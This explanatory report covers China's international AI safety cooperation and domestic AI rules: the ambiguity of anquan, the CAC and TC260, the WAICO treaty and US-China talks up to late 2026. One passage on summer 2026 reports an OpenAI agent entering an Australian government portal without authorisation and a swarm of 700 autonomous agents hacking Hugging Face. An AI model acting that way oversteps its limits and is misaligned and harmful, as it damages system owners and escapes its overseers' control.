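# China's international cooperation on AI safety and its domestic AI rules

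## What does "AI safety" mean in Chinese policy, and who makes the rules?

China cooperates with other countries on AI safety through organisations, talks and declarations that address the risks of artificial intelligence. Much of this cooperation dates from 2026. In July a group of states founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. In September China and the United States established a dialogue on AI and agreed to open a line of communication for serious AI incidents. In November China hosted the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), a group of 21 economies around the Pacific, with AI on the agenda.

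AI developers in China have worked under binding rules for several years. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identifies control over politically sensitive content as the main reason for those rules, and concerns about privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary reasons. Sheehan and Singer are researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank.

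Foreign governments, however, mostly want to talk to China about the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. One such danger is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Open-weight models make these dangers harder to manage, because anyone can download and run their trained parameters and the developer cannot recall them. Chinese companies release many of their models this way, and the government has generally supported them.

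### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Readers have to judge from context which one a writer means, and often it is both. Sheehan and Singer point out that this blurs the line between the extreme risks that foreigners mean by "AI safety" and a much wider field, from the cybersecurity of models to the policing of political content. An official who wants AI to be *anquan* may be worried about losing control of an AI system, a hacked server or a chatbot's answer about Taiwan.

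The English word used for *anquan* depends on the translator. One example is the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. The Chinese text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, calls for improving four qualities of AI technology: 安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性. The first is *anquan* with a suffix that turns it into an abstract noun. The official English version, the ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), translates the four as "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable".

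In July 2025 China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan. The Chinese text, Huanqiu's *人工智能全球治理行动计划* (2025), uses the same four nouns in the same order, but the English version, the Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), translates them as "safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness". Because the Chinese wording is the same, the change in the English is not evidence that Beijing moved from security to safety in less than two years. The English version of the Action Plan also translates *anquan* both ways, as "security" in the point on technical standards and as "safety" in the point on risk governance.

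Independent translators have not settled on one word either. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI in the newsletter ChinAI, writes "Safety/Security". News outlets use the two words interchangeably. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) describes Xi as asking for "safety" in the headline and addressing "security risks" in the line below it.

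The ambiguity has led to a dispute about how much China and the West agree. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese AI companies signed a pledge on "AI safety and security", as the English version put it, which included a promise to red-team their models (probe them with hostile questions). Singer read it as evidence of a surprising consensus with Western developers on preventing catastrophe. Alex Colville, in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), disagreed. Ten of the signatories had helped to write standards that the Chinese internet regulator released a few months later. Those standards also require red-teaming, but the first of the 31 risks they list is violation of "core socialist values", which includes undermining national unity.

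Colville is right that the shared vocabulary proves little, but *anquan* covers more than censorship. Six weeks after the article appeared, Chinese standards writers published a risk framework that covered loss of human control and AI help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The evidence favours Colville, though, on which meaning regulators act on. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, visitors to Shanghai's main AI conference in July 2026 reported that the authorities still concentrated on information security and content and gave less attention to catastrophic misuse and loss of control.

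This is a practical difficulty for foreign negotiators. In September 2026 a journalist asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about American technology leaders who wanted to slow AI down. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) carried his answer in English. In it, Guo spoke of keeping AI from "getting out of control", of holding "the bottom line of security" and of making AI "safe, reliable and controllable". The first phrase sounds like a promise about frontier AI, but the other two could equally describe the chatbot rules China already had. To know what such a statement commits China to, a negotiator has to find out which body would carry it out and with what legal instrument.

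### Who regulates and who negotiates

The Chinese Communist Party has final authority over AI policy. Its top leaders work through commissions that rank above the ministries, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* gives the most detailed public account of them. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission oversees the internet regulator, and the Central Science and Technology Commission coordinates state programmes in AI and chips. Party meetings set the direction in brief phrases, and the ministries then have to work out the details. A Central Committee meeting in 2024 called for "oversight systems to ensure AI safety". A later study session of the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, went further and mentioned technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI,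 called this some of the most specific language on safety mechanisms in any high-level document so far.

The State Council, China's cabinet, issues regulations that bind the whole country. Its vice-premiers oversee different ministries. Ding Xuexiang is responsible for planning and science, Zhang Guoqing for industry, and He Lifeng for finance and the trade negotiations with the United States.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the body that matters most to an AI company. It regulates online content, data and algorithms, and it runs the filing system, under which certain public AI services must register and pass a security assessment before they can launch. The CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, which partly explains why content ranks so high in the CAC's idea of *anquan*.

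Other ministries hold pieces of the field:

- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards. With nine other bodies it issued measures on ethics review in April 2026, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry, steers investment and computing infrastructure.
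- The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research.
- The Ministry of Public Security enforces network security and pursues cybercrime.

According to Asia Society, none of them has both the expertise to test frontier models and the authority to act on the results across all these fields. The United States has much the same gap.

TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, writes the detailed tests. It is formally part of the Standardization Administration but works under the CAC's guidance. Experts from companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contribute to its documents. TC260 cannot fine anyone, so its influence comes from regulators using what it writes.

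Unlike the bodies described above, the Foreign Ministry represents China in AI talks and states the country's principles. In October 2026, for instance, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", as Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reported. But the ministry lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct the CAC or the planning commission, in Asia Society's judgement, and it relies on outside scholars, above all at Tsinghua University. Chinese diplomats can therefore agree to a meeting or a text, but changing what the CAC demands of a company takes a decision from above both institutions.

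The first US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, suffered from this. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese foreign-policy officials. Asia Society sees generalists in both delegations, but its account of the Chinese delegation agrees with Brookings'.

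The division of labour has exceptions. The CAC organises its own diplomatic showcase, the World Internet Conference, and a vice-minister of science represented China at the Paris AI summit in 2025. *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (Zhao, 2026) reports that when Wang presented a white paper on global governance in June 2026, Zhou Haibing, a deputy head of the planning commission, answered the question about AI. These officials have domestic powers, so their presence in a delegation is a better sign of serious intent than another statement from the Foreign Ministry.

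### Which documents bind

Chinese policy documents on AI look alike in translation but differ widely in how binding they are. The table lists them from highest rank to lowest.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Can the state enforce it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Yes | Cybersecurity Law, which now has a clause on AI |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Yes | Network data security regulations |
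| Departmental rule | The CAC or a ministry, often several jointly | Yes, within the limits of higher law | Interim measures on generative AI services (2023) |
| Mandatory national standard | National standards authorities | Yes | Labelling of AI-generated content |
| Recommended national standard | National standards authorities | Not by itself | Basic safety requirements for generative AI |
| Framework | TC260 | No | AI Safety Governance Framework |
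| Diplomatic initiative | The president or the Foreign Ministry | No | Global AI Governance Initiative |

China has no general AI law. In 2025, *AI Safety in China* saw no rush to pass one, and in October 2026 it was still covering drafts by experts.

A company may in principle ignore a "recommended" standard, but the CAC applies such standards when it decides on a filing, so developers who want to offer a public chatbot treat them as mandatory. The draft of the standard on generative AI, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, deals mainly with content the Party objects to, according to its translators at Georgetown University.

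Non-binding documents can also develop into binding ones. In November 2023, weeks after Xi announced the Initiative, a CAC official named Gao Lin proposed using it to guide the writing of standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. TC260 then presented its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) as a way of implementing the Initiative. Four months later, TC260 drafted a list of the technical standards that the framework would need, and by October 2025 some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. Which parts of the guidance become binding matters as much as how quickly they do. The Initiative calls for AI to always remain under human control, but the labelling requirements became enforceable first.

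### The 2023 Initiative

The Global AI Governance Initiative is a short document that later Chinese proposals repeatedly refer back to. Its safety provisions call for testing and assessment based on risk levels, for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, and for "prudent and responsible" military use. It also supports discussions at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI.

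At least as much of the text concerns sovereignty and access. The Initiative calls for foreign providers to obey the laws of the countries they serve, and opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another state's "social systems". It also calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop AI, and for developing countries to have a greater say and more help. It opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. This wording fits American export controls on chips, though the Initiative does not name them.

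It uses words like "should", "call on" and "oppose", but sets no deadline, defines no threshold of danger and creates no body to monitor compliance. Xiao (2026), in *China's vision for global AI governance*, calls it the normative foundation and the 2025 Action Plan the step towards practical cooperation. Xiao, who is vice dean of Tsinghua's institute for AI governance, also writes that for many poorer countries the uses of AI are more pressing than debates over frontier models. The Action Plan has a similar balance, with one of its thirteen points devoted to safety governance.

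### Timeline, October 2023 to December 2026

The list below leaves out speeches that led to no text, meeting or institution. It has three entries for the last months of 2023, four each for 2024 and 2025, and eight for 2026, all from May onwards. Most of the increase in 2026 came from talks with Washington, which account for three of that year's entries and none of those for 2025. Each entry counts equally, whether it is a training workshop or a founding agreement.

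- **18 October 2023:** Xi announces the Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023).
- **23 October 2023:** China submits it to the UN with the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).
- **November 2023:** China signs the Bletchley Declaration at the first global AI safety summit, in Britain.
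- **May 2024:** China and France issue a joint statement on AI governance, one of the steps covered in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024).
- **14 May 2024:** Chinese and US officials hold their first intergovernmental AI dialogue, in Geneva.
- **July 2024:** China publishes the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024).
- **16 November 2024:** Xi and President Joe Biden affirm that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons.
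- **February 2025:** Chinese institutions launch a network as counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes.
- **26 July 2025:** China releases the Action Plan, and Premier Li Qiang proposes a global AI cooperation organisation, as reported by Cheng (2025), in *China releases AI action plan days after the U.S*.
- **September 2025:** China presents its "AI+ International Cooperation Initiative" at the UN.
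- **November 2025:** Xi promotes WAICO at APEC, whose members adopt an AI initiative for 2026–2030, according to AI Safety in China.
- **19 May 2026:** Beijing announces a new AI dialogue with Washington, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
- **16 July 2026:** Founding members sign the WAICO agreement.
- **17 July 2026:** China forms AI partnerships with 28 countries at the Shanghai conference, by the account of Asia Times.
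- **24 July 2026:** China hosts an APEC forum on AI, whose statement supports open-source models with strong security measures, as Zhitongcaijing (2026) reported.
- **7–12 September 2026:** Representatives of 37 countries attend a workshop in Beijing, covered in Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026).
- **September 2026:** Chinese and US teams discuss AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).
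- **25–26 September 2026:** Both governments announce the dialogue's establishment and plans for an incident channel, in statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).
- **18–19 November 2026:** APEC leaders meet in Shenzhen, where Xi calls for cooperation on AI safety and President Donald Trump rejects global regulation, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) put it.

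## What is the World AI Cooperation Organization, and what can it do?

WAICO is the only permanent organisation in the timeline created by treaty. By November 2026, 38 countries had signed the treaty, but China was still working to get WAICO running. Its known functions lean towards economic development, and none would allow it to test an AI model or inspect a company.

### From proposal to treaty

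Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation on 26 July 2025, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) described the proposal as part of a Chinese effort to make AI development and governance "open, inclusive and equitable". President Xi Jinping backed the proposal on 1 November at the APEC leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea. By June 2026 the government was stepping up its preparations and inviting all parties to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

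Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before the next World AI Conference opened. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, and Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Brasil de Fato reported in *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) that Esther Dweck, the minister for management and innovation in public services, represented Brazil. Official accounts differ on who signed for Russia. The Chinese ministry names Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of the presidential office, while the Russian government's newspaper, Rossiyskaya Gazeta, names the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, in *Более 25 стран договорились о создании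 организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026).

Xi announced the organisation's establishment the next day and called it "an important milestone in the history of AI development". Xinhua, the state news agency, headlined its report *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

Signing a treaty usually shows that a government intends to join it, but the treaty binds the country only after the country ratifies or accepts it under its own procedures. The treaty takes effect when the conditions in its text are met, often a minimum number of ratifications. The Standing Committee of China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November 2026 in a one-sentence decision. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that China was the first country to ratify it. Economic Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, emphasized that ratification took less than four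 months.

Russia followed within two weeks, when Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree accepting the agreement. The decree appeared on the government's legal portal on 18 November. According to the Russian broadcaster Vesti, it instructs the foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government. This suggests China is the treaty's depositary, the state that collects the ratifications and tells the other members when the agreement takes effect.

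### What the agreement provides

The Foreign Ministry's notice of the signing is the closest thing to an official summary of the agreement. Neither the notice nor the ratification decision reproduces the agreement's text. The table shows what the notice covers.

| Point | What the Foreign Ministry's notice gives |
|---|---|
| Legal status | An independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter |
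| Aims | To promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" |
| Principles | Extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits; putting people at the centre |
| Seat | Shanghai |
| Governing bodies and staff | Nothing |
| Voting | Nothing |
| Budget and contributions | Nothing |
| Ratifications needed for entry into force | Nothing |
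| Powers over members or companies | Nothing |

The governments that signed have the full text, which may well cover all of these points, but outsiders cannot tell from the notice who will run WAICO. Most members are developing countries, which could together outvote China if each country has one vote. Their numbers would matter much less if votes follow financial contributions, or if China pays for a secretariat that sets the agenda. "Independent" here means only that WAICO is not a UN agency, despite the reference to the Charter.

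For "safe" in the English notice, Xinhua's Chinese report of the ceremony uses *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security. The phrase therefore does not commit WAICO to work on loss of control or any other particular danger.

The most specific account of WAICO's functions is a secondary source, the RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). The RCC is a regional body for communications authorities in post-Soviet countries, six of which signed the agreement. According to this account, WAICO's three objectives are to widen international cooperation, improve access to AI technologies and services, and promote "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI. The account lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI products from different countries work together, and supporting open-source AI.

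Safety appears in one of the organization's objectives but is not named in any of its functions. Access is a development goal, and Rossiyskaya Gazeta similarly describes the organization's purpose as preventing a digital inequality that the race to develop AI could make worse. Interoperability and open-source software mainly help trade and adoption.

Standards could serve either purpose. A standard can specify how to check whether a model helps people make biological weapons, or how an operator must be able to shut down an AI agent. It can also cover routine matters such as data formats. If WAICO does any serious work on frontier AI, it would most likely start with standards, so the first subjects it chooses will help show whether it is doing such work.

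Support for open-source AI helps poorer countries, which can run and adapt open models without a foreign company's permission. It can also work against the safety objective, since developers cannot recall open models after releasing them. The RCC's list includes no tests or safeguards that developers would have to put in place before release.

### Could it set rules, test models or inspect anyone?

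Harmonising standards is the closest WAICO comes to making rules. International technical standards are normally voluntary. A government can make them compulsory, by law or in the way the CAC does with "recommended" standards, but each member would decide whether to do so, and members have no publicly reported obligation to adopt what WAICO produces.

Even with a mandate to test AI models, WAICO would need evaluators, computing power and access to the models, preferably before their release. The official summaries mention none of these. Inspections would also need the consent of the states involved, which the International Atomic Energy Agency gets by signing safeguards agreements with countries.

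The full agreement could contain powers that the summaries leave out. This is unlikely for a power as unusual as inspection, because China has promoted WAICO heavily and would have had good reason to mention it. An inspection power would also be hard to reconcile with the 2023 Initiative, which strongly emphasizes national sovereignty.

Even if WAICO had inspectors, they could not inspect most of the companies whose models worry governments. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are American, and the United States is not a member. The leading developers they could inspect would be Chinese. Outside tests of those developers' models would be valuable to other countries, but China would have to agree to them, and it has announced no such agreement through WAICO.

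### Who signed and who stayed out

Reports differ on whether the 29 signatories of 16 July include China. In the Associated Press report *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, Ng and Chan (2026) wrote that 29 countries had signed an agreement "with China", which would make 30 signatories including China. Xinhua counted China among the 29, naming Wang Yi as China's signatory and then referring to "the other countries". The Russian news agency Sputnik did so more explicitly, listing the signatories as Russia, China and 27 others.

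The regional breakdown also supports a total of 29 countries, including China. MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. These add up to 28, and China brings the total to 29. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters, gives a similar breakdown.

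Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That brings the total to 37, but in November the ministry counted 38 founding members. The original 29 could have excluded China, or one more country could have signed without being covered by the July notice. The second explanation is better because it agrees with Xinhua, Sputnik and the regional figures. The count is therefore 29 countries including China on 16 July and 38 by 9 November.

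The next table groups the known signatories by region. It counts Georgia as European and leaves out the 38th member, which none of these accounts identifies.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 13: China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and five others | 3: Brunei, Iran, Viet Nam |
| Africa | 10 | 3: Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
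| Europe | 3: Belarus, Russia, Serbia | 1: Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3: Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | 1: Dominica |
| Total | 29 | 8 |

The later signings were lower-key than the July ceremony. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, but ambassadors signed for most of the other countries. A chargé d'affaires, the diplomat who runs an embassy when there is no ambassador, represented Viet Nam. All of these countries still count as founding members, so China evidently kept that status open after the first ceremony.

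The regional figures rule out the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and every member of the European Union as original signatories, and none of these joined at the end of July. The Chinese ministry, Xinhua and the RCC do not name Japan or India among the Asian signatories. The conference that opened the day after the signing drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). The new organisation has only 38 members, about a fifth as many as the United Nations.

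Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, nevertheless welcomed WAICO warmly. He attended the signing and the next day described the organisation as a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative. He also said that every nation needed "a seat at the table", which WAICO is still far from providing. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thought it could become a leading institution in global AI. To do that, it would need more of the countries that build the most capable models, as it has only one so far.

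### Xi's pledges and the months since July

In his announcement, Xi promised that China would provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries over five years and give 30 countries access to a Chinese AI weather tool that provides early warnings. He also promised more cooperation on AI with six regional and political groupings, including the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the BRICS countries.

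The training pledge of 1,000 places a year is modest for the number of countries it covers. If every place went to WAICO's 37 foreign members, each country would get about 27 a year, and the pledge covers developing countries in general. This could still help a small ministry that has no AI specialists. The content of the training will matter more than the number of places. A course on evaluating models would build some capacity for safety work, while a course on using Chinese AI products would mostly build a market for those products.

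The weather tool is the more tangible offer, because a government can check whether it has access and whether the warnings arrive in time. It does not address the dangers of frontier AI. Both promises are China's own, so Xi could have made them, and China could keep them, without WAICO.

Since July, the main reported steps for WAICO itself have been signatures and ratifications. In November, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China would continue to promote the organisation's 实体化运行, roughly its operation as a real institution, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. The wording implies that it was not yet operating as one. The September workshop in Beijing, with representatives of 37 countries, may count towards the 5,000 training places Xi pledged, but it was a Chinese event rather than a WAICO one. The pledge runs until 2031, so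 slow delivery in the first five months would be weak evidence of whether China will keep it.

### A rival to Pax Silica or a service to developing countries?

George Chen, a partner at the Washington consultancy The Asia Group, told the Associated Press that WAICO could be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica. The United States launched Pax Silica in late 2025 to work with allies and partners on AI supply chains. By July 2026, its signatories included Japan, Britain, Australia, the Philippines, Israel and India.

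China is unlikely to have conceived WAICO as a response to Pax Silica, since Li proposed it in July 2025, months before Pax Silica existed. China may still have pushed the project harder, or presented it differently, once Washington had its own group. Xi certainly had American policy in mind in his speech. He opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI, a longstanding Chinese complaint that applies to the restrictions on China's access to advanced technology. He also said that AI should not be a "solo performance" by one country.

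The two bodies also do different work. Pax Silica deals with supply chains, while WAICO's known functions are standards, interoperability and open-source AI. WAICO does not promise advanced chips to countries that need them, and Pax Silica offers little to those that want free models and training. In principle, a government could join both.

WAICO's membership gives Chen's reading more support. None of the six Pax Silica signatories above is a named member, and the members include long-standing opponents of Washington such as Russia, Cuba and Iran. But Brazil, Indonesia and Viet Nam are also members, and they have important ties with the United States as well as China. They are unlikely to form an anti-American bloc, and their membership is more easily explained by what they hope to get from China.

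In the Chinese account, WAICO answers a call from the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Economic Daily argued that these countries are badly under-represented in AI governance, and that this governance is fragmented. WAICO's membership fits the complaint about under-representation well, since it included at least 13 African countries by the end of July. WAICO does less to reduce fragmentation, because it adds another institution to a crowded field and most countries, including many developing ones, have not joined.

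The functions fit the Chinese account too, because poorer countries want access and open-source AI. They also suit Chinese companies. Ng and Chan report that Chinese open-source models appeal especially to developing countries because they often cost less than American ones, and the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model to coincide with the Shanghai conference. If WAICO's members build on Chinese models and agree on standards that match them, Chinese suppliers gain customers who would find it costly to switch. Chen saw no conflict between the two readings, and also took Xi's speech as a signal that China could be a reliable partner for the developing world.

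Both readings are therefore partly right, though WAICO's functions support the Chinese one better than the comparison with Pax Silica. Whether developing countries will have a real say in WAICO or mainly receive what China offers depends on the voting rules and the budget.

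## What have China and the United States agreed on AI safety?

The United States has not joined WAICO, so it and China discuss AI in separate talks. In November 2024 the two governments affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a channel for sharing information about AI incidents. None of these commitments is a treaty, and neither government has published rules for the dialogue or the channel.

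### The Geneva talks and the nuclear understanding

Officials from the two countries first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The meeting ended without a joint statement, and no second round followed. According to Brookings, the United States wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI, including misuse by China, while China objected to American restrictions on its technology. Agreement was harder because the United States sent experts who could not relax export controls, while China sent diplomats who could not speak for the regulators who supervise AI companies.

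The talks contributed to one result, the nuclear understanding that President Joe Biden and Xi reached in Lima on 16 November 2024, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

That understanding covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both militaries can still use AI in the systems that inform the decision, for example to read satellite images or warn of incoming missiles. A false alarm from such a system could lead a person to order a launch. The understanding also gives neither country a way to check that the other is complying.

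Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, wants to build on it. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and proposes that the two countries agree on red lines and detailed procedures for assessing risk. He would also bring in other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia.

### What brought the subject back in 2026

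After Geneva, the two governments held no formal talks on AI risks for two years. In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos for the official dialogue to resume. At the Munich Security Conference a month later, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks.

Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, which helps defenders but would also help attackers. In May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign-policy think tanks, cited Mythos as an example of how fast general-purpose AI was advancing. Its researchers warned that loss of control could cause security problems in fields from nuclear weapons to finance. They argued that only China and the United States had the resources and influence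 to lead the world towards effective governance.

The American government had a narrower aim. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would try to halt the "proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors. A criminal group with a model like Mythos could attack banks or power grids in either country, so both governments would gain from keeping such models out of criminal hands. But the aim is awkward for Beijing because Chinese companies release many open-weight models.

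Another reason to talk, according to Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, is that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. She thought a "sweeping cooperation framework" was unrealistic and suggested narrower projects, including technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel exercises, and a way to communicate about AI incidents.

Several incidents over the summer showed what she meant. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* recounts that in June an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, got into an Australian government portal without authorisation. In July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, acting autonomously, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) links such incidents to growing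 calls for independent safety evaluations and common global standards.

### From Beijing to Washington

President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Afterwards, China's Foreign Ministry announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but it gave no agenda. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had already suggested a broad one, a "race to the top" on safety in which both countries would check their safety measures before going ahead.

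Bessent counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important achievements of the visit. He expected them to start within four to eight weeks, but they started after about eighteen weeks.

Meanwhile, the dispute over copying American models got worse. Before the Beijing summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). On 8 September, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and accused them of malicious distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one without permission. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation "groundless".

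Twelve days later Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters that the dialogue now existed and that its next meeting might be in about two months. Bessent also said the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work.

The AI discussion was part of a round of trade consultations. China Daily described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", and China's Commerce Ministry called them the first dialogue on AI between the two sides.

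The choice of negotiators partly solves the problem of 2024. Bessent and He Lifeng are both senior economic officials who were already meeting about tariffs, so they have similar responsibilities and a working relationship. He Lifeng also outranks any minister. But neither the US Treasury nor He's trade team tests AI models, and the CAC answers to a Party commission that He does not run. If the talks turn to technical questions, both delegations will need to bring other people.

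China's Foreign Ministry seems to have lost the leading role it had in Geneva. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry referred the question to the "competent authority", which it did not name.

During a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". Trump agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

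On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, concluded in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. They noted that American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. The White House published its fact sheet a few hours later, but their conclusion still holds because the two governments issued separate lists of outcomes that night and the next day.

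### The American and Chinese texts

The American text is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese text is the Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which the State Council also published. Each has only a few sentences on AI, and the wording is nearly the same in both.

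| Point | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits" | The same words |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

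The two governments' accounts differ most visibly in what they call the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese government kept "AI" in its own text, and Xi was still using that term in November.

The two texts have the same scope because the Trump administration uses the word "superintelligence" for all AI. AI researchers usually reserve it for a system far more capable than people, and a channel only for incidents with such systems would go unused until one existed.

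The other differences between the two texts matter less. "Established" suggests that a dialogue is already under way, while "agree on the establishment" suggests that it still has to be set up. But both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that the New York meeting was the first. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. Under either wording, the deadline had passed by the end of November.

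Both texts commit the governments to exchange views and to create a channel. They do not mention loss of control or tests of models. They also do not mention non-state actors, which Bessent had given as the purpose in May. AI is seventh of the eight items in the Chinese list.

The Chinese text adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", which would be a separate line for the armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the military contacts and working-level talks as an effort to make the relationship less dependent on the two leaders.

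### How an incident channel would work

If a swarm of American AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese bank, Chinese investigators would trace the attack to computers in the United States and might conclude that the American government was behind it.

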